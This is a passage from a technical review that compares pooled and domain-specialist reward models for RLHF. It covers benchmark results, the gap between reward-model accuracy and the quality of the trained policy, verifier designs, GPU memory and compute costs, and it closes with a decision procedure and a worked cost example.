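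However, the policies may have reached the limit of this setup. DPO on the Tulu preference data took the same starting policy to 60.3 without a reward model. A more capable policy or a longer run might have benefited from a better reward model. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide a later decline.

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best at picking answers and among the worst at training the policy, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original policy, and the gap remained. Training the reward model only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, had a smaller effect in the same direction.

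These results matter to developers who want to use reward models published by others as specialists. A math reward model whose base model is unrelated to the policy's could lose more from that mismatch than it gains from specializing. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

### Evidence that mismatch is not always harmful

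Other experiments have trained good policies with reward models from a different model family than the policy. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) used a Llama-based Skywork reward model to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that reasons before answering. The policy's average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 21.1 to 39.2.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, offer a closer comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on chat prompts with three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had all learned from the same preference data:

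| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 78.6 | 54.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 80.0 | 53.5 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and the last two columns are win rates on open-ended requests. The reward model from the policy's own family did about as well as the similarly sized Llama one, so using a reward model from a different family seems to have done little harm here. The most accurate reward model produced a clearly better policy on AlpacaEval 2 but not on the other two benchmarks.

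Large differences between reward models can affect the trained policy. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a Llama policy with three reward models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B. The policy's chat average reached 14.8 with ArmoRM, which they consider the weakest, compared with 35.4 with the older Skywork model and 39.0 with Skywork-Reward-V2. But a reward model that is better for chat is not necessarily better for other tasks. The policy trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 14 points lower on a general knowledge test than the one trained with the older Skywork model.

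### Good judges that are poor trainers

Benchmark accuracy may be a particularly poor guide for generative reward models that reason before their verdict, the kind Su and colleagues compared. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this problem in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. They then used this reference model to label other pairs of stories, and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. Some of the smaller models gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first.

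Raychev and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy with online DPO. For each prompt, the reward model chose between two of the policy's stories. The reference model compared stories from the trained policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

The reasoning reward models were more accurate on the fixed test pairs at every size. But policies trained with the verdict-only models reached a higher peak Elo rating in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, the average gap was 126 points in favor of the verdict-only models. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

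More training could also make a reward model more accurate but less useful. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model was right on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint produced the better policy. In another run, a policy trained with a reasoning reward model peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. That was below the 542 that a policy had reached when trained with the same reward model before the reward model had any preference training.

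The reference model may have favored the verdict-only reward models because it was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model judge 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by verdict-only models won 42, which is no clear advantage. The two kinds of reward model also differed in training method, so reasoning may not explain the difference. A high rating also didn't always mean good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only model's policy opened with the same line.

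*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case on general prompts. Two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues blame correct verdicts that reward models reach for bad reasons, such as preferring a comforting answer because it uses bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasoning with a reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 test, RRM-32B's reasoning failed this check in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

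They then trained reward models in two ways. One method rewarded only correct verdicts, much as Su and colleagues did, and the other required sound reasons too. The policy average covers eight benchmarks, on which the starting policy scored 53.9:

| Reward model | Correct verdicts, RewardBench 2 pairs | Correct verdicts with sound reasons | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 82.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
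| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8 | 70.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 87.9 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on verdicts made it 6.5 points more accurate, but the policy trained against it was half a point worse. The accuracy gain is slightly larger than the specialists' average lead in the study by Su and colleagues, so a lead of that size doesn't guarantee a better policy.

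Lai and colleagues report correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policies they trained. The correlations rise to 0.92 to 0.96 when a verdict counts as correct only if its reasons are also sound. These figures come from a handful of policies and probably depend heavily on the one that collapsed. The smaller differences in the table don't follow the stricter measure closely. Still, a developer comparing a pooled generative model with specialists could check their reasons as well as their verdicts.

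### A pooled reward model against a verifier for math

Yin and colleagues came closest to testing pooled against separate rewards in an actual training run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 2,500 competition math prompts and 2,500 chat prompts. In one design, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled model that led RewardBench 2, scored every answer. In the other, it scored only the chat answers, and a verifier marked each math answer 1 or 0 against the answer key.

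They ran the pooled design twice with different random seeds. Their main results use the run in the third column here:

| Benchmark | Before training | Pooled reward model | Pooled, other seed | Verifier for math, reward model for chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| OlympiadBench (math and physics) | 38.7 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Minerva (science and math) | 35.7 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 47.8 |
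| AIME (hard competition math) | 7.7 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 43.4 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 81.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 44.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 |

The verifier adds 2.4 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on AIME over the main pooled run. The other pooled run solves only two fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems than the verifier run and scores slightly higher on AIME. The verifier's advantage in math is therefore no larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

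The pooled design led by 6.0 to 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance, although the verifier design had only one run. The two designs scored almost the same on Arena-Hard. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged both benchmarks. Yin and colleagues checked some of their other runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and got the same order, but they did not check these two designs.

Part of the AlpacaEval gap may come from the scale of the rewards. In the verifier design, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scores of 0 and 1. PPO reinforces an answer more strongly the further its reward exceeds the expected reward. A chat answer that scores four points above expectation is only 0.2 above it after the division. A correct math answer is 0.5 above expectation if the policy had an even chance of solving the problem, so it has two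 and a half times as much influence. A different divisor would change this ratio, but the study reports results only for 20.

### One reward after the other

Yin and colleagues also applied the rewards in sequence, which avoids mixing two scales in one batch. Each stage used 5,000 prompts:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with verifier only | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
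| Chat with reward model only | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Math with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training with the verifier first gave the best MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, but the sequential runs had twice as many prompts and training steps as the mixed ones. No run used the reward model to score both stages, so the gain may come from the extra training. On AlpacaEval 2, both sequences did worse than chat training alone. The divisor played no part in these runs, so it can't be the only reason policies trained partly with a verifier do worse on that benchmark.

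The most surprising result is that the policy trained only on chat did about as well on MATH500 as the one trained on math with a verifier, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned math or statistics and the reward model had no answer key. An analysis of the mistakes showed that the policy's reasoning had improved, not just its answer formatting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8 with the verifier on math prompts and to 47.2 with the reward model on chat prompts.

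Yin and colleagues repeated part of the study on Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
| Math with reward model | 79.8 | 14.9 | 39.1 | 74.7 |
| Chat with reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 63.6 | 85.1 |

On the same math prompts, the verifier leads on MATH500 and the pooled reward model leads on the other three benchmarks. None of the larger runs mixed math and chat prompts, so the two designs can be compared directly only for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

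### What the verifier result implies for specialists

A verifier that checks answers against a key judges final answers more reliably than a learned math specialist would. If replacing the pooled model with a verifier hardly improves the policy's math, replacing it with a learned specialist probably wouldn't help much either, at least in short runs like these. This inference could be wrong, because a learned specialist can give a nearly correct solution more credit than a hopeless one, while a verifier gives both zero.

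The runs were also short enough that the policy may mostly have learned to use skills it already had. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. Longer training on harder problems could give the policy more chances to exploit a pooled reward model's mistakes in math, and a specialist or verifier might then matter more. Yin and colleagues didn't train or test for safety, so their results don't show whether a safety specialist would help.

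### The missing experiment

A search of papers posted since June 2025 found no reinforcement learning run that directly compares learned domain specialists with a pooled reward model. Su and colleagues did not train policies with their reward models, Meta did not train a version of Llama 2 with a single reward model, and BayesianRouter chose among general reward models. Other work on several domains, such as *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), uses the prompt's domain to choose a verifier, much as NVIDIA's Nemotron training does.

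To test whether the difference survives reinforcement learning, researchers could take the domain reward models and the pooled model from a matched comparison and use each design to train the same starting policy on the same prompts. They would need to try more than one way of putting the domain models' scores on a common scale, and judge the resulting policies with tests that none of the reward models had influenced.

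They would also need several runs per design. The two pooled runs by Yin and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on MATH500. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of two points 80% of the time would take about eight runs of each design. At 26 GPU-hours per run, the 16 runs would take roughly 410 GPU-hours, not counting reward model training.

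## What several reward models cost, and when cost decides

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has to weigh an uncertain improvement in the policy against costs that are much easier to calculate. Replacing one pooled reward model with three specialists barely changes some of these costs and triples others.

### Labels and training runs

A pooled reward model and several domain models can train on the same preference pairs, so dividing the data doesn't by itself require more labels. But a specialist may need more if it does worse without the other domains' data, as the code specialist did in the HelpSteer3 study. Those labels could be expensive. If a programmer takes ten minutes to compare two programs, labeling 10,000 more pairs takes about 1,700 hours.

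Labels are much cheaper when a program can produce them. Su and colleagues took 24,277 of their 25,000 math pairs from problems whose answers a verifier could check. But a developer with such a verifier can often use it as the reward too, and so has less need for a separate math reward model.

A learned router also needs labels. Before policy training, Wu and Lu ran four reward models on 50,402 labeled pairs, for a total of about 202,000 judgments.

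Training three specialists need not take more computation than training one pooled model. Suppose a developer tries nine combinations of settings for each model, with one pass over the data each time. With the 74,086 pairs from Su and colleagues, the search for the pooled model processes 666,774 pairs, and the three specialist searches together process the same number. However, the developer must supervise 27 runs instead of nine.

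Distilling the specialists into one model takes much more compute. In Su and colleagues' method, the student generates up to 1,024,000 judgments (8 × 128 × 1,000), or about 4 billion tokens at 4,000 tokens each, and the specialists must score every token.

### Memory and the number of calls

In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a reward model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB and three take 48 GB. All three fit on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, leaving 32 GB for scoring.

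The generative reward model that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano has 235 billion parameters. Its weights alone take up 470 GB, which requires six 80 GB GPUs. Three models of that size take up 1,410 GB and require 18. Six GPUs would leave only 10 GB to spare, and servers often hold eight, so a realistic comparison is 8 GPUs against 24. The model uses only 22 billion of its parameters per token, which reduces computation but not memory.

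Routing multiplies memory but not scoring work, because each prompt still goes to one model. An ensemble multiplies both. The table assumes 2,048 answers per training step and one call per answer for each model that judges it:

| Design | Memory, 8B models | Memory, 235B models | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 16 GB | 470 GB | 2,048 |
| Three specialists with a router | 48 GB | 1,410 GB | 2,048 |
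| Ensemble of three | 48 GB | 1,410 GB | 6,144 |

The router adds little. The one that Wu and Lu trained reads each pair with a 135-million-parameter model, which takes about 0.3 GB.

Loading several reward models can still leave too little GPU memory for training the policy. Wu and Lu tested their router with eight reward models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The reward models filled seven of the server's eight GPUs, leaving one for training the policy. The fastest reward model alone needed only one GPU for scoring. Training with the router took longer than with that model alone, but less time than with a majority vote of all eight.

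In the main experiment, a majority vote of four reward models took four times as many calls as a single model but improved accuracy little. It labeled 83.2% of the HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, it scored 85.6%, below the best single model's 87.7%. Policies trained with the vote also did worse on all five benchmarks than the best policy trained with a single reward model.

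### What a judgment costs

Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens. A generative model with 22 billion active parameters performs about 176 trillion to generate a 4,000-token judgment, eleven times as many, not counting the operations needed to process the answers it judges. The generative model is also slower for the same amount of arithmetic, because it generates tokens one after another while a scalar model processes all its tokens at once.

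Longer judgments add to this cost. The criteria that Su and colleagues used in distillation made the student's judgments 26% longer, so each later call to the student costs about a quarter more.

With a generative reward model that compares answers in pairs, the choice of pairs can matter more than the number of models. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 128 prompts per step with 16 answers to each. Comparing every answer with every other takes:

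16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons per prompt, or 128 × 120 = 15,360 per step

NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, the last one with the first:

16 comparisons per prompt, or 128 × 16 = 2,048 per step

Every answer appears in two comparisons, once first and once second, which reduces the effect of any preference for one position. At 4,000 tokens per judgment, the circle uses about 8 million tokens per step and the full set about 61 million.

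In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same batch size and the same kind of generative reward model, and chose the full set to get a better training signal. Their preference training ran for roughly 30 steps, which takes about 461,000 comparisons with the full set and would take about 61,000 with the circle. Each answer's score averages 15 comparisons instead of two. If the errors were independent, this would cut the noise by a factor of 2.7, but one model's errors tend to repeat. Yang and colleagues don't report a run with the circle, so it's unclear how much the extra comparisons helped.

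Comparing all pairs takes 7.5 times as much computation as the circle, while an ensemble of three models takes three times as much as a single model. A developer who can run one model on all pairs could therefore run three on the circle with less than half the computation.

Verifiers use compute too. Yang and colleagues needed 427 seconds on 384 processor cores to test the 2,048 programs from one step of code training, or about 80 core-seconds per program.

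### How much of a training step goes to scoring

Generating answers usually takes the largest part of a training step. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at more than 68% of the time in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a math model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) found lower shares, 49% and 58%, for a 32-billion-parameter policy on two workloads.

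Three sources allow an estimate of the share that scoring takes:

- *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, about 0.1% of the total.
- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rounded figures for a 70-billion-parameter model, with 5 to 8 seconds of reward scoring in a step of 50 to 75 seconds. That is about 10%.
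- Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, trained an 8-billion-parameter software engineering agent. Generation took 54% of the step, policy training 23% and setting up the agent's environment 15%, which leaves at most 8% for scoring.

Generative reward models can take a larger share of training time. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a system that scores finished answers while the policy is still writing others. For three policies, training was 1.18 to 1.48 times as fast as when all answers were scored at the end. If the whole gain came from removing the wait for rewards, that wait had taken at least 15% to 32% of the original time. The scoring included code tests as well as a language model judge, so the judge wasn't responsible for the whole wait.

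These shares determine how much an ensemble slows each step. If scoring takes 10% of a step, tripling the scoring work without adding GPUs makes the step 20% longer. If scoring takes 32%, the step becomes 64% longer. A router avoids this increase, but it can leave hardware idle.

### Idle hardware

Suppose three specialists run on three equal servers, every prompt takes the same time to score, and 60% of prompts go to the first server, 25% to the second and 15% to the third. If scoring all the prompts takes 100 units of work, a step that can't continue until the busiest server finishes has to wait 60 units of time. The three servers could do 180 units of work in that time, so average use is about 56%. With a copy of the pooled model on each server, any server could take any prompt, and the same work would take about 33 units of time.

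A developer can give the busiest specialist reward model more GPUs, but the best way to divide them changes with the mix of prompts and the length of the answers. Yang and colleagues avoided some of the waiting by training jointly only on tasks with similar answer lengths and checking times. They trained on competitive programming in a separate stage because its tests are slow.

GPUs reserved for reward models also sit idle while the policy writes answers. Gao and colleagues reserved 4 of 32 GPUs for a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters, and those four averaged 7.4% use, equivalent to about a third of one GPU. If a developer reserved four GPUs for each of three specialist reward models and divided the same work among them, average use would fall to about 2.5%, and the policy would have 20 GPUs instead of 28.

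Gao and colleagues moved the reward model to a serverless pool, which assigns GPUs to a model only when it has requests. Use of the reward GPUs rose from 6% to 88%, and the time spent collecting answers in each step fell by half. Reward models suit such a pool because their weights don't change during policy training. Several domain reward models could share a pool too, though one that is rarely used might have to load before it can score a response.

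### Keeping the models current

Developers have to refresh a reward model when the policy's answers change, as Meta did for Llama 2. Specialists have an advantage when only one domain changes. With the data from Su and colleagues, a developer could retrain the code specialist on 24,201 pairs and leave the other two unchanged, while retraining the pooled model would take all 74,086. Briefly training the pooled model on just the new code pairs would take less compute than retraining it fully, but Puri and Prakash found that training on a single field can damage judgments in others.

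The advantage disappears when the policy changes in every domain. The developer then has to retrain and test three models, possibly refit the curves that put their scores on a common scale, and check that the router still picks the best model.

More models also mean more processes that can fail. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran policy training, generation, task environments and judges on one cluster. At about 1,000 GPUs, programs starting at the same time often tried to use the same network port, which crashed runs. Each additional reward model server adds to this risk.

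### Sharing most of the weights

An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model to change its behavior while the original weights stay fixed. LoRA, a common kind, adds about 42 million parameters (84 MB) to Llama 3.1 8B at a typical size (rank 16, on all the main weight matrices). Three LoRA specialists and their shared base take about 16.3 GB, compared with 48 GB for three separate models. Serving software such as vLLM can apply different adapters to different prompts in the same batch, so the specialists can share GPUs and the 60/25/15 imbalance no longer matters.

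Adapters can work well for reward models. Pan's best small reasoning specialist used one, and in Puri and Prakash's politeness experiment, training an adapter did about half as much damage as updating all the weights. Neither result compares adapters with fully trained specialists across several domains. If the shared base is a good pooled reward model, the developer can switch the adapter off for prompts whose domain is unclear.

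Separate output heads need even less memory and compute. A head that turns the 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama's final state into one score takes about 8 KB. One pass through the network can provide the input for every head, so an ensemble of heads needs about as much memory and compute as a single model. But if the network is frozen, a head can only reweight information that the network already extracts. The 20 heads studied by Wang, Mu and colleagues largely duplicated one another.

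Merging averages the weights of several specialists into one model, which takes no more compute to run than a pooled model. Results so far are poor. The merged model from Paul and colleagues scored more than ten points below a pooled one, and Pan's merges failed too. A developer could also merge a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned for math, which would require no math preference pairs. The developer would still have to test the merged model in every domain, because merging can damage the skills it was meant to combine.

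### Loading models in turn

Reward models don't have to occupy GPUs while the policy generates answers. *G-Core* (2025) describes moving the policy to CPU memory once its answers are done, then loading a generative reward model onto the same GPUs. Three domain reward models could take turns in the same way, so the GPUs would need only enough memory for one at a time.

Loading a model from CPU memory onto a GPU can be quick. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a top speed of 63 GB per second for the link between them. At that speed, a 16 GB model loads in about a quarter of a second, and a 470 GB model spread over eight GPUs, each with its own link, loads in about one second. Switching models takes longer in practice because the software also has to rebuild its working state.

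Zhao and colleagues go further and move GPUs between writing, scoring and policy training as the workload changes. In tests on 128 GPUs, each move took seconds. Their system processed 1.8 to 2.1 times as much as one that used all the GPUs for each task in turn, and 1.5 to 2.0 times as much as one with fixed groups of GPUs. The tests used one generative reward model at a time. With three reward models, CPU memory would have to hold a copy of each model's weights, but the system would never have to update those copies during a run.

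Taking turns on the same GPUs isn't always faster. In one test in *WeChat-YATT* (2025), a reward model that took turns with the policy on 32 GPUs needed slightly longer to score the answers than one with 24 GPUs of its own in verl, a widely used training framework. RollPacker keeps the policy and the judge on the same GPUs, but has to hold at least half of the judge's weights in CPU memory and stream them in as needed, which adds considerable overhead. It hides part of this delay by scoring while the slowest answers are still unfinished. That can leave plenty of time, since *History Rhymes* reports that the first GPU to finish its answers was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

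Small reward models have the opposite problem, because a single one may not use a GPU's full capacity. *TeleBoost* (2026), a paper on training video models, found that calling several light reward models one after another wasted capacity, and it recommends running them at the same time on the same GPU.

### Scoring more efficiently, and scoring offline

Before paying for more GPUs, a developer should check how efficiently the existing ones run. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) timed small scalar reward models on a laptop GPU. With eight answers per batch and every answer padded to the same length, the main model scored 10.0 answers per second. Grouping answers of similar length raised this to 53.7. In a separate test, compiling the model cut the typical time per answer from 57 to 19 milliseconds. The gains on large server GPUs may differ, but in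 this test grouping sped up scoring by a larger factor than an ensemble of three would have slowed it.

Rejection sampling and best-of-n don't need all the reward models in memory at once. After the policy has written its answers, the developer can load the math specialist, score the math answers, and then do the same for code and safety. Peak memory is therefore the same as for one model. At 53.7 answers per second, the laptop would score 16 answers to each of 100,000 prompts, or 1.6 million answers, in a little over eight hours.

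Online reinforcement learning needs scores for new answers at every update, so offline scoring doesn't suit it. A developer can therefore try specialists in rejection sampling first, without keeping them loaded, and keep them loaded for online training only if they prove useful in that trial.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Assign a verifier to every task that a program can check reliably. Compare reward models only on the remaining prompts.
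2. Improve the pooled model first. Try different domain weights, and tell the model which criteria apply to each prompt. Both cost far less than maintaining several models.
3. Measure the specialists' lead in a matched comparison. Weight each domain by its share of the training prompts and subtract the expected routing errors. If the 95% interval for what remains includes zero, keep the pooled model unless a larger test shows a gain.
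4. Calculate the extra GPU-hours for memory, scoring and waiting over the whole training run, and add the cost of labels and maintenance.
5. Work out what the same budget would buy for the pooled model, such as a larger base model, more preference pairs or more comparisons per answer. Choose specialists only if they gain more.
6. If they do, pick the cheapest way to run them. Load them in turn for offline scoring, or try adapters on a shared base for online training. Consider distillation if many policy runs will use the same reward model.
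7. Train a policy with each design before committing to a long run, because a lead on test pairs may not carry over.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer's prompts are 60% math, 25% code and 15% safety, and none come with answer keys or tests. The developer has the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-based models from Su and colleagues. The table uses their average accuracy on four benchmarks per domain. The third row assumes that the router sends 5% of each domain's prompts to the wrong model. It gives misrouted code and safety prompts the accuracy of a model trained only on math, and misrouted math prompts the accuracy of the untrained base model.

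| Design | Math | Code | Safety | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 81.8 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| Specialists, perfect routing | 86.9 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 82.1 |
| Specialists, 95% routing | 86.2 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 81.5 |
| Distilled model | 86.0 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 81.9 |

With 95% routing, the specialists lead the pooled model by 3.2 points, mostly because of math. They take 42 GB of memory instead of 14 GB, but all three fit on one 80 GB GPU, so the developer can put a full set on each scoring GPU and avoid the imbalance between servers. The main drawback is that each GPU has 38 GB left for judgments in progress instead of 66 GB, which may slow scoring somewhat. At this size, the extra memory and possible slowdown are no reason to reject the specialists.

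The distilled model scores slightly higher than the imperfectly routed specialists and needs no router, but the developer has to generate up to 1,024,000 judgments to train it. A policy run of 500 steps with 2,048 comparisons per step needs the same number. For a single run, distillation would therefore roughly double the number of judgments, so the specialists are the better choice. For several runs, the developer generates the distillation judgments only once, and the distilled model becomes attractive because it is simpler.

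Before doing either, the developer should retrain the pooled model with the length correction and the criteria, neither of which it had in the study. That one run might recover much of the 3.2 points and make the other options unnecessary.

The answer changes if the reward models have 235 billion parameters, because three specialists then need 24 GPUs instead of eight. If each of the 500 steps takes five minutes, the run lasts about 42 hours and the 16 extra GPUs use about 670 GPU-hours. The specialists' lead is also less certain at this size, since Su and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, and in the HelpSteer3 study the pooled 70-billion-parameter model beat its specialists. The 16-run policy experiment described earlier would take about 410 GPU-hours with a small policy, which is less than the extra GPU-hours for this one run. The developer should run that experiment first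 and stay with one reward model unless the specialists produce a better policy.
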